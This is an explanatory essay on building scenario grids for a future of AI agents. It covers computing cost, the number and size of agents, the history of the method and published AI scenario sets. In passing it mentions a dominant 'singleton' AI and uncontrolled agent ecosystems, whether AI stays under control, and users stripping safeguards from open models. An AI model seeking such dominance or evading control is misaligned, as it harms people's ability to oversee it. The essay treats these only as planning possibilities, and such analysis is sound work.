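# Many Small or Few Large AI Agents: Scenarios Built on the Cost of Computation and the Number of Agents

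## Scenario matrices, AI agents and the cost of running them

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can forecast well. A planner writes short accounts of several plausible futures and checks how a decision made today would fare in each. The best-known version combines two unknowns to make a grid of four cells, with one future in each cell. Planners who think about a world with many AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by taking actions, with limited human direction) face two main unknowns, which are how much it costs to run an agent and how many agents there will be. "The number of agents" can mean at least five different quantities, and "the cost" can mean at least four.

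### Planning without a forecast

Pierre Wack, an economist who ran the business environment division of Royal Dutch/Shell's planning department from 1971 to 1981, argued in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will look much like today, he wrote, and most of the time it does. When the world changes, the forecast fails just when a whole strategy depends on it. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent economic forecasters had the American economy growing by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack did not think better forecasters would fix this, and he wanted planners to accept uncertainty and reason about it.

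*The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) defines a scenario as a description of a possible future state, a story of how such a state might come about, or both. The European Environment Agency similarly distinguishes scenarios from forecasts, saying that scenarios concern what might happen and make no claim about what will. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy* presents an Oxford version of the method whose users refuse to attach any probabilities, because they believe nobody can assign precise ones in turbulent conditions. A grid built this way cannot show which of its four futures is the likely one, so a planner who wants to know that needs evidence about prices, performance and incentives.

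Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, say that leaders can test a strategy against each scenario and refine it. They also summarise a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a new director wanted a twenty-year strategy in 2005. A team picked from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the center became an "integrator", linking NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the center's traditional assumptions. The integrator idea was later revived, and the center formed alliances and industry partnerships in line with it. The study's lead researcher had spent more than three decades at NASA, so this is an insider's account,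 and it is hard to say how much of the change would have happened without any scenarios.

### Where the two-by-two grid comes from

The method began in the late 1950s, when researchers at RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the military, defined "states of the world" in which competing weapons systems or strategies would have to perform. The central figure was Herman Kahn, who wrote about how a nuclear war might go. According to the business magazine strategy+business, Leo Rosten, an acquaintance of Kahn's in the film world, suggested the name "scenarios". By the mid-1960s Kahn's approach was producing dozens of possible forecasts at a time, often generated on mainframe computers. According to the magazine, it would probably have become too complex to survive if Wack and another person from Shell had not sought Kahn out.

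Wack was then working for Shell's French company, and he tried the idea on two unknowns. The first was whether natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil in France, would be plentiful or scarce. The second was whether the French state would keep favouring national oil companies, a regime that held down Shell's market share, or liberalise to fit European Community policy. Two options for each unknown gave four scenarios.

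The grid disappointed him. Working out each scenario in the detail of a normal Shell plan would have almost quadrupled the work. Worse, crossing two obvious uncertainties "did not help much with decision making" because it produced obvious, simplistic strategies that conflicted with one another. A later set of four scenarios for the whole group covered a wide range of futures, each internally consistent, but top management could find nothing in it to act on either.

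Wack got further once he separated the uncertain from what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, a flood will reach the towns downstream within days. Shell's planners looked for predetermined elements in oil by studying the producing countries one by one, and found that Iran's reserves would shrink quickly relative to its output in every scenario. They concluded that Iran would stop trying to pump more and start trying to charge more, which nearly settled a question that had looked open. The article's introduction claims that Shell's managers were prepared for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing.

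The grid nonetheless became the most widely copied part of this work. Peter Schwartz, who headed scenario planning at Shell in the 1980s, co-founded the consulting firm Global Business Network in 1987 and described the method in his 1991 book *The Art of the Long View*. Bishop and colleagues credit Wack with creating the matrix approach and Schwartz with popularising it. They list 23 techniques for developing scenarios and regret that most practitioners do not know there is more than one.

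### The steps

Guides to the Global Business Network method number its steps differently but present them in the same order. Suppose an insurance company is deciding whether to use AI agents to handle its claims.

1. **Focal question.** The group names the decision it faces. FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, a workshop guide, suggests starting from whatever keeps the participants awake at night. The insurer might ask: should we sign a five-year contract with one AI vendor?
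2. **Driving forces.** The group lists the social, economic, political, environmental and technological forces that bear on the answer. Here these might include chip prices, electricity supply, insurance law and the number of competing vendors.
3. **Ranking.** The group scores each force twice, once for how much it matters to the decision and once for how uncertain it is. A force that scores high on both is a *critical uncertainty*. Predetermined elements drop out at this point because, as the management-training site Mind Tools notes, they have to be the same in every scenario. The policies that the insurer has already sold are one: claims on them will arrive whatever happens to AI.
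4. **Two axes.** The group picks two critical uncertainties and gives each a pair of contrasting outcomes. Crossing them makes the grid.
5. **Four narratives.** For each cell the group writes a story of how the world got there and what it is like to do business in it. Then it tries out the decision from step 1 in all four.
6. **Signposts.** The group chooses observable signs that would show the world moving towards one cell rather than another, and somebody keeps watch for them. For the insurer, a vendor's published price list could serve.

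A group can do all this in a day or half a day. The method is fast because it discards material, and it discards the most in step 4. FoAM warns in its guide that cutting a long list of forces down to two can create tension among participants, and that the grid tends to produce opposites and extremes at the expense of subtler worlds. It also describes the resulting scenarios as evocative but not very surprising, closer to useful caricatures of the present than to radical imagination.

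Wack's trouble with his French grid suggests a further danger: two axes can seem clear even when people mean different things by them. Gas was easy to measure, but AI agents are not, so a group that labels the ends of one axis "few agents" and "many agents" has to agree on what it is counting.

### What counts as an agent, and what to count

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe agents as systems that take a general instruction, then make and carry out complex plans on their own, which can include buying, selling and making agreements. Their example is an instruction to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. A program that reads an insurance claim, requests the missing documents, checks the policy and issues a payment is an agent in this sense, unlike a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

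An agent acts on behalf of somebody, whom economists call the *principal*. Hadfield and Koh compare this relationship to a contract that cannot cover every case. Whoever specifies the agent's goal leaves gaps, so even a system that optimises very well may optimise for something nobody intended.

Suppose the insurer goes ahead. It buys access to one vendor's model and sets up 20 agents, each with its own job, instructions and permissions. One takes in motor claims, for example, and another looks for fraud. On a busy Monday, 1,000 copies of the model are running at once. How many agents does the insurer have?

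| What one counts | Meaning | The insurer's number |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Distinct trained systems | 1 |
| Instances | Running processes, or copies, of a model | 1,000 |
| Deployed agents | Configured roles, each with its own job and permissions | 20 |
| Principals | People or organisations on whose behalf the agents act | 1 |
| Developers | Companies that built the models | 1 |

All five answers are correct, and they can change separately. At three in the morning, the number of instances might fall to 30 while the number of deployed agents stays at 20. If the insurer moves half its work to a rival vendor, it has two models and two developers but still 1,000 instances. If it gives each of 1,000 policyholders a personal agent that argues the policyholder's side of a claim, the number of principals rises from one to about a thousand, even if the vendor changes nothing.

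Whether a scenario counts instances or models can change its conclusion. Hadfield and Koh consider a market in which AI agents shop for people and sometimes misjudge what their owners want. They explain that these mistakes do not distort prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. A thousand agents running on many unrelated models might come close to meeting those conditions, but a thousand instances of one model probably would not, because they would all share any bias the model had towards a particular marketplace. Counting instances would then suggest a market of many small buyers, when counting models would show one large buyer with a bias.

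The number of developers matters separately because it affects *concentration*, which is how few developers or owners control the most capable systems. Concentration can be high even when there are billions of instances.

### Four kinds of cost

Cost needs the same treatment. The figures in what follows are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

*Training cost* is what a developer spends to produce a model. The developer pays it once, before any instance does useful work, and has to recover it from later sales. Most vendors bill by the token, a chunk of text that is often a word or part of one. If training costs $100 million and customers then use 10 trillion tokens, the developer has to recover $10 per million tokens. If customers use 100 trillion tokens, that amount drops to $1. The insurer pays part of the training cost indirectly, through the vendor's prices.

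The *cost of computation* is the price of a unit of computing work, such as an hour on a rented chip. It depends on things like chip manufacturing and electricity, but not on which model runs on the chip.

The *price per token* is what the vendor charges for *inference*, which means running a trained model. It depends on the cost of computation and on how much computation each token takes. If a chip costs $2 an hour, a large model might produce a million tokens an hour on it, and a small model ten million. A million tokens would then cost $2 to produce with the large model and 20 cents with the small one, even though the cost of computation is the same for both. The vendor adds its margin and a share of the training cost.

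The *cost of a finished task* is everything the vendor bills for one piece of work, retries included:

cost of a task = price per token × number of tokens used

The second factor depends on how the agent works. An agent that reads the whole file, reasons at length, checks its answer and starts again when it finds an error can use many times more tokens than one that drafts an answer and sends it. *Agent size* is the computing power that one agent uses while it works, and it depends on both the size of the model and the amount of reasoning the agent does.

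So the price per token can fall while the cost of a task rises. The insurer upgrades its claims agent after two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Tokens per claim | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Vendor's bill per claim | $0.20 | $0.80 |

The price per token has dropped by 80%, but the agent uses twenty times as many tokens, so each claim costs four times what it did. With the price at a fifth of its old level, the cost of a claim rises if the agent uses more than five times as many tokens as before.

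The insurer can spend more on AI per claim and still lower its total cost if the new agent makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the old agent mishandled half of its claims, the new one mishandles a fifth, and a clerk needs $5 of working time to correct each mishandled claim. In year 1 the average claim cost $2.70, of which $0.20 was for the agent and $2.50 for the clerk. In year 3 it costs $1.80, of which $0.80 is for the agent and $1.00 for the clerk.

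The insurer's budget links the two unknowns, cost and number. Suppose the insurer spends $20,000 a month on the agent. In year 1 that paid for 100,000 claims. In year 3 it pays for only 25,000, though it would have paid for 500,000 if only the vendor's prices had changed. The budget now buys five times as many tokens, so if each instance produces tokens at the same speed as before, the 25,000 long jobs keep five times as many instances busy as the 100,000 short ones did. The insurer still has 20 deployed agents and a single model.

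## Building the grid: four futures from two axes

No published study appears to use the cost of running AI agents and the number of agents as its two axes. The nearest is a two-by-two grid that David Mallon, Brad Kreit and Natasha Buckley of the consulting firm Deloitte published in 2026. Its first axis is whether companies treat agents as labour, with employee IDs and defined roles, or as infrastructure that runs behind the scenes. Its second is whether the gains spread widely or go to a few winners. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, charts five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated its development is.

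The grid described here therefore combines drivers that published authors name separately. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, comes closest to naming both. He describes four long-run outcomes:

- a *singleton*, where one superintelligent system gains an advantage that nobody can counter
- a *multipolar* world, where treaties or rivalry keep any one system from getting that far
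- an "ecosystem" of many interdependent agents that nobody can switch off
- an upper bound, where machines never learn to work without human instructions

Six constraints decide between these outcomes, including the energy that computing takes and the difficulty one agent has in outpacing the others. But Takahashi arranges his outcomes as branches of a tree, not on a grid with cost and number as its axes. *Some drivers impacting the use of agentic AI*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, also lists better computing performance and cheaper training among the forces behind the spread of agents.

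On the grid, cost means the cost of computation and number means how many instances run at once, though people disagree about whether copies of one model are separate agents.

### How price, number and size fit together

One equation connects the two axes:

N = B / (p × k)

N is the number of agents running, B is what their owners spend per day, p is the price of a unit of computing, and k is agent size, measured as the number of units one agent uses per day. The equation is true by definition, like distance = speed × time, and can't predict anything by itself. It is useful because it makes it hard to forget a variable.

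*Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contains a simpler version. It estimates how many copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could run when the first one arrives. An AGI is a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can do. The essay divides the available computing power by the computing power that one AGI needs. In the equation above, B/p is the computing power available to somebody who has to pay for it.

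Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2 and each agent uses five chip-hours a day. An agent then costs $10 a day, and $1 million a day runs 100,000 of them. Now the price falls tenfold, to 20 cents an hour, and the budget stays the same. The owners can buy ten times as many chip-hours and use them in several ways:

| What the owners do | Agents running | Chip-hours per agent per day | Cost per agent per day |
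|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price fall | 100,000 | 5 | $10 |
| Run more agents of the old size | 1,000,000 | 5 | $1 |
| Run the old number, each ten times as large | 100,000 | 50 | $10 |
| Split the gain evenly | about 316,000 | about 16 | about $3.16 |

With the even split, the owners get about 3.2 times (the square root of 10) as many agents, each about 3.2 times as large.

More generally, suppose the price falls by a factor of F and the owners put a share s of the gain into size. Each agent then grows by a factor of F^s, and the number of agents grows by a factor of F^(1−s). The whole gain goes into number when s is 0 and into size when s is 1. The share can also exceed 1. If agents grow twentyfold while the price falls tenfold, the same budget runs only 50,000 agents, half as many as before.

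So even with perfect forecasts of the price and the budget, we would know only the total amount of computing, N × k, and not the number of agents.

The even split follows from a rule of thumb in AI engineering. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling rule, a developer who gets more computing for training should increase the model's parameters (the numbers it learns) and its training data in equal proportion. With 100 times as much computing, the developer trains a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much data. The new model needs about ten times as much computing to produce each token. If the developer then runs the model on its training chips, which have 100 times the computing power it had before, it can run about ten times as many copies of a model ten times as large.

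Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used this rule in an estimate that *Counting AGIs* explains. He calculated that the chips that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 could do about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that the model needed about 10¹² operations per token. That gives 3 million tokens per second. He counted ten tokens per second as one worker, so the chips could run 300,000 copies. He then expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, assumed instead that better algorithms would keep the cost of inference roughly flat as models improved. On that assumption, k stays constant and all the growth goes into the number of agents, which partly explains why he expected about 100 million human-equivalents.

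These are assumptions about k, and neither establishes what owners will do when computing gets cheaper. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's existing computing capacity could support tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks.

Because k is an average, it can also hide large differences between agents. If 100,000 agents cost an average of $10 a day, each could cost about $10, or 99,000 could cost $1 a day and the other 1,000 could cost $901.

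### The four cells

We can use the example's numbers to work out what each cell of the grid requires. "Costly" means $2 per chip-hour and "cheap" means 20 cents, while "few" means 100,000 agents and "many" means a million.

| | Few agents | Many agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Costly computing** | $1 million a day, at 5 chip-hours per agent | $10 million a day at 5 chip-hours per agent, or $1 million a day at half a chip-hour |
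| **Cheap computing** | $1 million a day at 50 chip-hours per agent, or $100,000 a day at 5 chip-hours | $1 million a day, at 5 chip-hours per agent |

A fall in the price of computation can by itself move the world from costly computation and few agents to cheap computation and many agents. Reaching either of the other two cells also requires a change in the budget or in the size of the agents.

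#### Cheap and many

In this future, almost everybody runs agents. *What can we learn from a billion agents*, from MIT, begins with a grocery run in 2030 by a shopper who has a personal AI assistant. Companies run thousands of agents. Deloitte cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will have 150,000 of them by 2028. An insurer would hear from its policyholders' agents all day. Arguing would cost almost nothing, so the agents would dispute sums too small for a person to bother writing a letter about.

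This world can consist of small agents only if they can do the work, which is doubtful for harder tasks. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) tested small and large agents on search and coding tasks of varying length. It found that small agents alone are unlikely to be enough for many high-value applications, and that developers should choose a model's size for each task. That suggests a mixture, like the one with 99,000 agents at $1 and 1,000 at $901.

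The agents also have to work together without being overwhelmed by messages. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), a survey of the field, warns that communication becomes a formidable problem as the number of agents grows. It also describes systems in which agents add helpers when the workload rises and drop them to save money when it falls. In such systems, N could change from minute to minute without any human deciding to change it.

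Many agents could belong to only a few owners. *A plausible AI economic scenario*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes "superstar firms" that need only hundreds of employees because AI systems do the rest of the work. Such a firm could run millions of instances for one principal.

#### Costly and few

This cell resembles an older picture of advanced AI. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) pointed out that people often assume they could clone an AI system as many times as they liked, even though models at the time needed dozens of chips just to store their parameters.

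Governments, AI developers and the largest companies run the agents here, and they use them only for questions with very valuable answers. The insurer might pay for an agent to investigate a disputed factory fire and leave its motor claims to clerks. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* warns that AI could deepen the advantages of incumbents if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents. *Counting AGIs* argues that if AGI were so expensive that only a few copies could run, the world would look virtually unchanged just after its invention.

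This would last only if chips or electricity stayed scarce, and the laws of physics don't guarantee that they will. Takahashi puts the theoretical minimum energy for one arithmetic operation at roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and estimates that the human brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations per second on about 10 watts. At that minimum, a machine could do as many calculations per second on 0.01 watts. Real chips use far more energy per operation, so they have a lot of room to improve, although Takahashi adds that conventional computers would need a large amount of energy to go far beyond human performance.

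The recent trend in cost also counts against this cell. Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. That figure reflects better algorithms as well as cheaper computing, so it isn't a measure of p. Still, it suggests that "costly and few" is more likely to describe the newest and most capable agents than agents in general.

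#### Cheap and few

A legal limit on what agents may do is one of two quite different ways to get here. Researchers at RAND simulated the economy from 2025 to 2045 under a policy that embraced AI agents and another that limited AI to narrow tools that help people work. The economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average. With only tools, the insurer's clerks would have excellent software but would still approve every payment themselves.

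If RAND's estimate is even roughly right, it is also a reason to doubt that such a limit would last. A country that kept agents out would give up a lot of growth, and companies would have a strong incentive to call their agents something else. Governments would need to enforce the limit for as long as computing stayed cheap.

Organisations can also use cheap computing to build larger agents. In this scenario, a handful of them run enormous agents that think about one problem for days. The insurer might rent time on one to reread every claim it has ever paid. The extreme case is Takahashi's singleton, a single dominant system. He argues that such a system would need orders of magnitude more computing power than any rival to be safe from being outsmarted, because many problems get harder so quickly that returns grow only slowly with extra computing power. This makes a world with a few large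 agents more plausible than a world with just one.

#### Costly and many

Agents could be numerous even if computation is expensive. Skilled workers are expensive too, and employers hire millions of them because their work is worth more than their wages.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts something similar. It acknowledges that a group of agents can cost more than a single one and that many consumers would rather pay less for a worse answer, but argues that many tasks are valuable enough to justify the expense. It also argues that splitting up work can avoid waste, because an agent that does five independent subtasks in sequence is still carrying its stored working data from the first four when it reaches the fifth, while five agents working in parallel avoid this.

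In this cell, software companies, banks and drug developers could plausibly run thousands of agents at a time on work that earns back the cost. The insurer might do the same after a hurricane, when every day of delay loses it customers. For the cell to exist across a whole economy, agents have to earn more than they cost, or investors have to keep paying in the hope that they will. Alternatively, the agents could be tiny. A million agents that each use half a chip-hour cost no more than 100,000 ordinary ones.

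### The third variable

The phrase "many small or few large" combines two separate questions, how many agents there are and how large they are. A world with a big enough budget can have many large agents, and one with strict enough laws can have few small ones. This is a serious objection to any grid that has axes for price and number but not size. Its "cheap and few" quadrant would include both a world of restricted tools and a world of giant systems, which have little in common except the low number of agents.

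*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, looks at what happens if developers shift from improving AI mainly by training larger models to letting each copy use more computing while it works. Training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, which the developer can then use to run copies of it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, estimates that there could be millions of copies. If each copy needs 100 times as much computing, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many, for example, 20,000 instead of 2 million. At launch, the developer can then use the model for only 1% as many tasks as it could with an equally powerful model that got its abilities from training.

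The argument assumes that the number of chips is fixed, so it applies to the day of the launch and may not hold a year later. Ord also assumes that trained models stay at about the level of GPT-5 or improve slowly, and that most of the progress comes from computing used after release. He considers this one possible direction for the industry and describes another in which the 1% would not apply. Developers could let a model reason at great length during training, then train a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning. This would improve performance without changing k. DeepMind used a similar process to build AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, but Ord thinks it is unclear whether it will work for language models.

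The 1% figure is best taken as an order of magnitude. An equally powerful trained model would probably be larger, and larger models take more computation to run. Ord reports that ten times as much inference can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much training. A hundredfold increase in inference would then match roughly 9 to 100 times as much training, and under the Chinchilla rule the trained model would have 3 to 10 times as many parameters. On the same chips, the developer could run 3% to 10% as many copies of the slow-thinking model as of the larger one. But if the developer had to buy 9 to 100 times as many chips to train the larger model on schedule, it could also run copies on those chips, and the figure would drop to between 0.1% and 0.3%.

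Ord adds in a footnote that it may be better to think of the copies as slower rather than fewer. Two million copies that each take 100 times as long to finish a task do as much work per day as 20,000 copies at the old speed. A scenario writer who counts copies would put the first case under "many" and the second under "few", even though both use the same chips and do the same amount of work per day.

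The amount of computing can also change with the task. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simpler one. The same model could therefore be used for many small agents in the morning and a few large ones in the afternoon.

The easiest remedy for a planner is to write a size in every cell, as the grid above does with chip-hours. The "cheap and few" cell then splits into two scenarios that clearly need different plans.

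### When the axes move together

The other main objection is that the price of computation partly determines the number of agents. If the budget and the size of agents stay fixed, halving the price doubles the number of agents. Only two of the four cells are then possible, costly and few or cheap and many, and the grid reduces to a line between them.

This objection has some history. Carnegie Mellon's *Agents of Change* (2025) explains that models which did a lot of reasoning soon proved capable, but needed too much computing for most people to use them widely. The problem was worst for autonomous agents. Several developments then brought the cost down, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the change famous.

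But budgets change. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, as Josh You reports in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year, about 90 times the $433 million it spent in 2023. Some of that money pays for training, so the budget for running agents may have grown more slowly or more quickly. Even so, a buyer whose budget grows 90-fold can run many more agents at any likely price.

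Regulation can keep the number of agents small even when computing is cheap, as it does in RAND's world of tools, and so can ownership. *Counting AGIs* includes the argument that rival companies would compete for the same chips, and that a government that built AGI would probably run it only on computers it had secured. Computing could therefore be cheap for the owners of the machines while everybody else might still be unable to run an agent.

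The number of agents also affects the price of computation. If millions of people start running agents, they bid for the same chips, and the hourly price of using one rises. Epoch AI notes that demand for AI chips continues to outstrip supply. A boom may therefore combine many agents with costly computation until chip production catches up, so the grid should keep this scenario even though high prices discourage buyers.

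Because the axes are correlated, the four cells are not equally likely, and planners should mark the ones that need something unusual to happen. The Centre for Future Generations drew on a related technique for its scenarios called morphological analysis, in which an analyst lists several factors with their possible values, then removes the combinations whose values contradict each other. No cell of this grid contradicts itself, so all four can stay. Planners should mark the version of cheap and few that depends on a worldwide legal limit, because so many people would profit from breaking that limit. The version with a few giant agents doesn't need a mark, since it requires only that owners prefer larger agents to more agents.

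A planner who wants more independent axes can use total computing (B/p) and agent size (k) instead. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of agents. But total computing is harder to picture than a price, which is a drawback in a half-day workshop.

Unlikely cells can still matter to a decision. Suppose the insurer watches only its vendor's price list. When prices fall tenfold, it expects many small claims from its policyholders' agents and hires people to handle them. If the world is moving towards a few giant agents, those claims never come, and the insurer instead hears from one law firm whose agent has spent a week reading every policy the insurer has ever sold.

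## How published AI scenarios choose their axes, and how planners use them

The cost of computation and the number of agents are two of dozens of uncertainties about the future of AI. Since 2025, a regulator, a consultancy, a think tank, a government science office and an intergovernmental body have each published AI scenarios, and each picked different uncertainties. Their choices mostly depend on the decisions they or their readers have to make.

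### Two grids about agents

The ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI* starts from a list of drivers. They include the cost of training models, a drop in the cost of the computing that agents run on, the supply of training data, investment, the fear of being left behind and the hope of saving on staff. The regulator then looked for two critical uncertainties, judging importance by the effect on people's information rights and on regulation. It chose how capable agents become and how widely society adopts them. (It calls the result a four-by-four grid, though there are only four cells.)

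| | Low capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|
| **High adoption** | Just good enough to be everywhere | Ubiquitous agents |
| **Low adoption** | Scarce, simple agents | Agents in waiting |

The regulator's workload depends on both adoption, which affects how often complaints involve an agent, and capability, which affects what goes wrong. Widespread weak agents share the wrong data and generate false information about people. If agents are strong but rare, most of the harm comes from people misusing systems that work well, and each investigation is different.

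The ICO doesn't explain why it left computing cost off the axes. One likely reason is that it expects the cost to fall, and a factor whose direction seems settled is a poor critical uncertainty. Another is that a single cost axis would have to combine two different trends. In its annex on drivers, the ICO notes that the rising cost of training could concentrate control in the largest technology companies, while cheaper computing makes AI more accessible. Cost still features in individual scenarios. In "Scarce, simple agents", investment dries up and agents become more expensive for the average person. In "Agents in waiting", rising costs are one reason people might leave capable agents unused.

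Deloitte, a consultancy, writes for companies that are deciding how to organise their work, and its axes suit those readers. Crossing agents as labour or infrastructure with gains for many or for few gives four futures:

- In "the colleague machine" (labour, shared gains), people supervise agents singly or in small groups, so they prefer narrow agents whose work they can follow.
- In "the output engine" (infrastructure, shared gains), agents handle huge volumes of routine work, and tired staff have to check it.
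- In "the hollowed middle" (infrastructure, few winners), companies turn jobs into chains of agent tasks, and unemployment weakens demand for what they sell.
- In "the first-mover future" (labour, few winners), the early adopters have pushed less efficient competitors out of the market.

The first axis is partly a company's own decision. A company can't choose how its whole industry will treat agents, but it can choose how it treats them itself. This makes it harder to test a staffing plan against the scenarios, because staffing policy is also one of the axes. Deloitte also names four priorities that it considers worth pursuing in every scenario: governance, strategy, workforce planning and trust. Its human capital consulting practice helped carry out the analysis and has an obvious interest in advising companies on these priorities. That doesn't make the list wrong, but a second opinion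 would be useful.

### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations wanted more than two dimensions, so it used morphological analysis. The work ran from August 2024 to April 2025.

The team began with 25 parameters that could change a high-stakes decision, such as where to put billions in AI investment. It cut these to nine that were as causally independent of each other as possible. It dropped chip shortages as "upstream", because they matter through their effect on other factors, and job losses as "downstream", because they follow from other factors.

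Each of the nine became a yes-or-no statement:

- agents can reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps
- AI can speed up AI research at least threefold
- guardrails prevent large-scale misuse
- developers have a way to give AI systems their own goals even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work
- America's lead over China is less than a year
- one developer is at least a year ahead of all the others
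- anybody can download the parameters of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations (an *open-weight* model)
- the American and Chinese governments are in an all-out race
- at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models

Nine yes-or-no statements have 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team examined them in pairs and triplets, threw out those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty experts from outside the AI industry commented on drafts. The final set has five scenarios, each with two endings: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

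A single judgement can remove many combinations at the discarding stage. For example, the team decided that an all-out race between governments was unrealistic unless AI could automate AI research. This rule fixes two of the nine answers and leaves seven free, so it removed 2⁷ = 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. Another rule excluded combinations with both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, unless there was an international agreement. Under the published definitions, both could be true if the front-runner were Chinese, so the rule makes sense only if the front-runner is American.

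The team also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered futures with misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, but it didn't think the omitted futures were unlikely. Readers can therefore learn very little about open models from how often they lead to disaster in the finished set, because that frequency reflects the team's selection.

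To explain its results, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* returns to two axes, placing the scenarios by speed and concentration alone. In Plateau, developers run short of good data, and by 2027 small, cheap models run on phones and laptops. In Big AI, a few companies sell capable agents and increase their control of the market.

### Scores on six scales

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses six critical uncertainties:

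- **capability**: how far AI improves, and in which fields it matches people
- **distribution and model access**: how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and who can afford what they make
- **security**: whether AI stays under control, and how well malicious people exploit it
- **adoption**: how widely people use AI, and how much autonomy they grant it
- **labour displacement**: whether AI replaces workers or complements them
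- **global cooperation**: whether countries agree on rules or drift towards conflict

The office made its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. That set had five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Checking every outcome against every other left 13, and the experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. For the 2026 set, the office separated labour displacement from adoption and wrote new scenarios, which it scored from 1 to 5 on every scale:

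| | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Six scales with five points each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so these five rows are a tiny sample.

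Open Frontier is the only scenario that scores above 3 on distribution. Conflict in East Asia reduces the supply of computing power, and businesses switch from proprietary systems to open-weight models, which are cheaper and require less computation. In 2028 the valuations of the leading developers fall. By 2030 American, European and Chinese vendors compete at similar levels and prices stay low. Users can remove the safeguards from open models, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

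Slow Burn has the same capability score as Open Frontier, so comparing the two comes closest to showing the effect of wider access alone. Open Frontier scores two points higher on both adoption and displacement, and two points lower on security. However, the office also gave the two worlds different geopolitics, which may account for some of these differences. In computing cost and number of agents, Open Frontier resembles the version of "costly and many" with tiny agents. Computing is scarce, but businesses can still run many agents because each one needs little of it.

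*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), uses only one dimension, which is whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It describes each outcome by rating nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 is human level. The best systems of late 2024 were at 2 or 3 on all nine. In variants such as "Forgetful AI", one ability lags behind the rest. The paper treats concentrated ownership only as a factor that could speed up or slow down progress.

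These scenario sets differ in how much progress their slowest futures assume. Hobbs and colleagues, whose evidence runs to October 2025, include a future in which AI capabilities plateau at roughly the level of that time. The Government Office for Science's June 2026 scenarios include no such plateau, because even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026. A planner who borrows a "slow" scenario should check which baseline it uses.

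### Why none of them counts agents

None of the five sets has the number of agents as an axis, although all of them have something to say about it:

| Set | What it implies about the number of agents |
|---|---|
| ICO | Few in both low-adoption cells. Many in both high-adoption cells, where their traffic strains websites or their volume hides mistakes |
| Deloitte | Dramatic growth in "the output engine". In "the colleague machine", only as many as people can supervise |
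| Centre for Future Generations | Many small local models in Plateau. "Tireless digital workers" in one ending of Big AI |
| Government Office for Science | Many in every scenario. In Take-Off, one American partnership directs millions |
| Hobbs and colleagues | No number. Several agents that check each other's work are a way to make AI more reliable |

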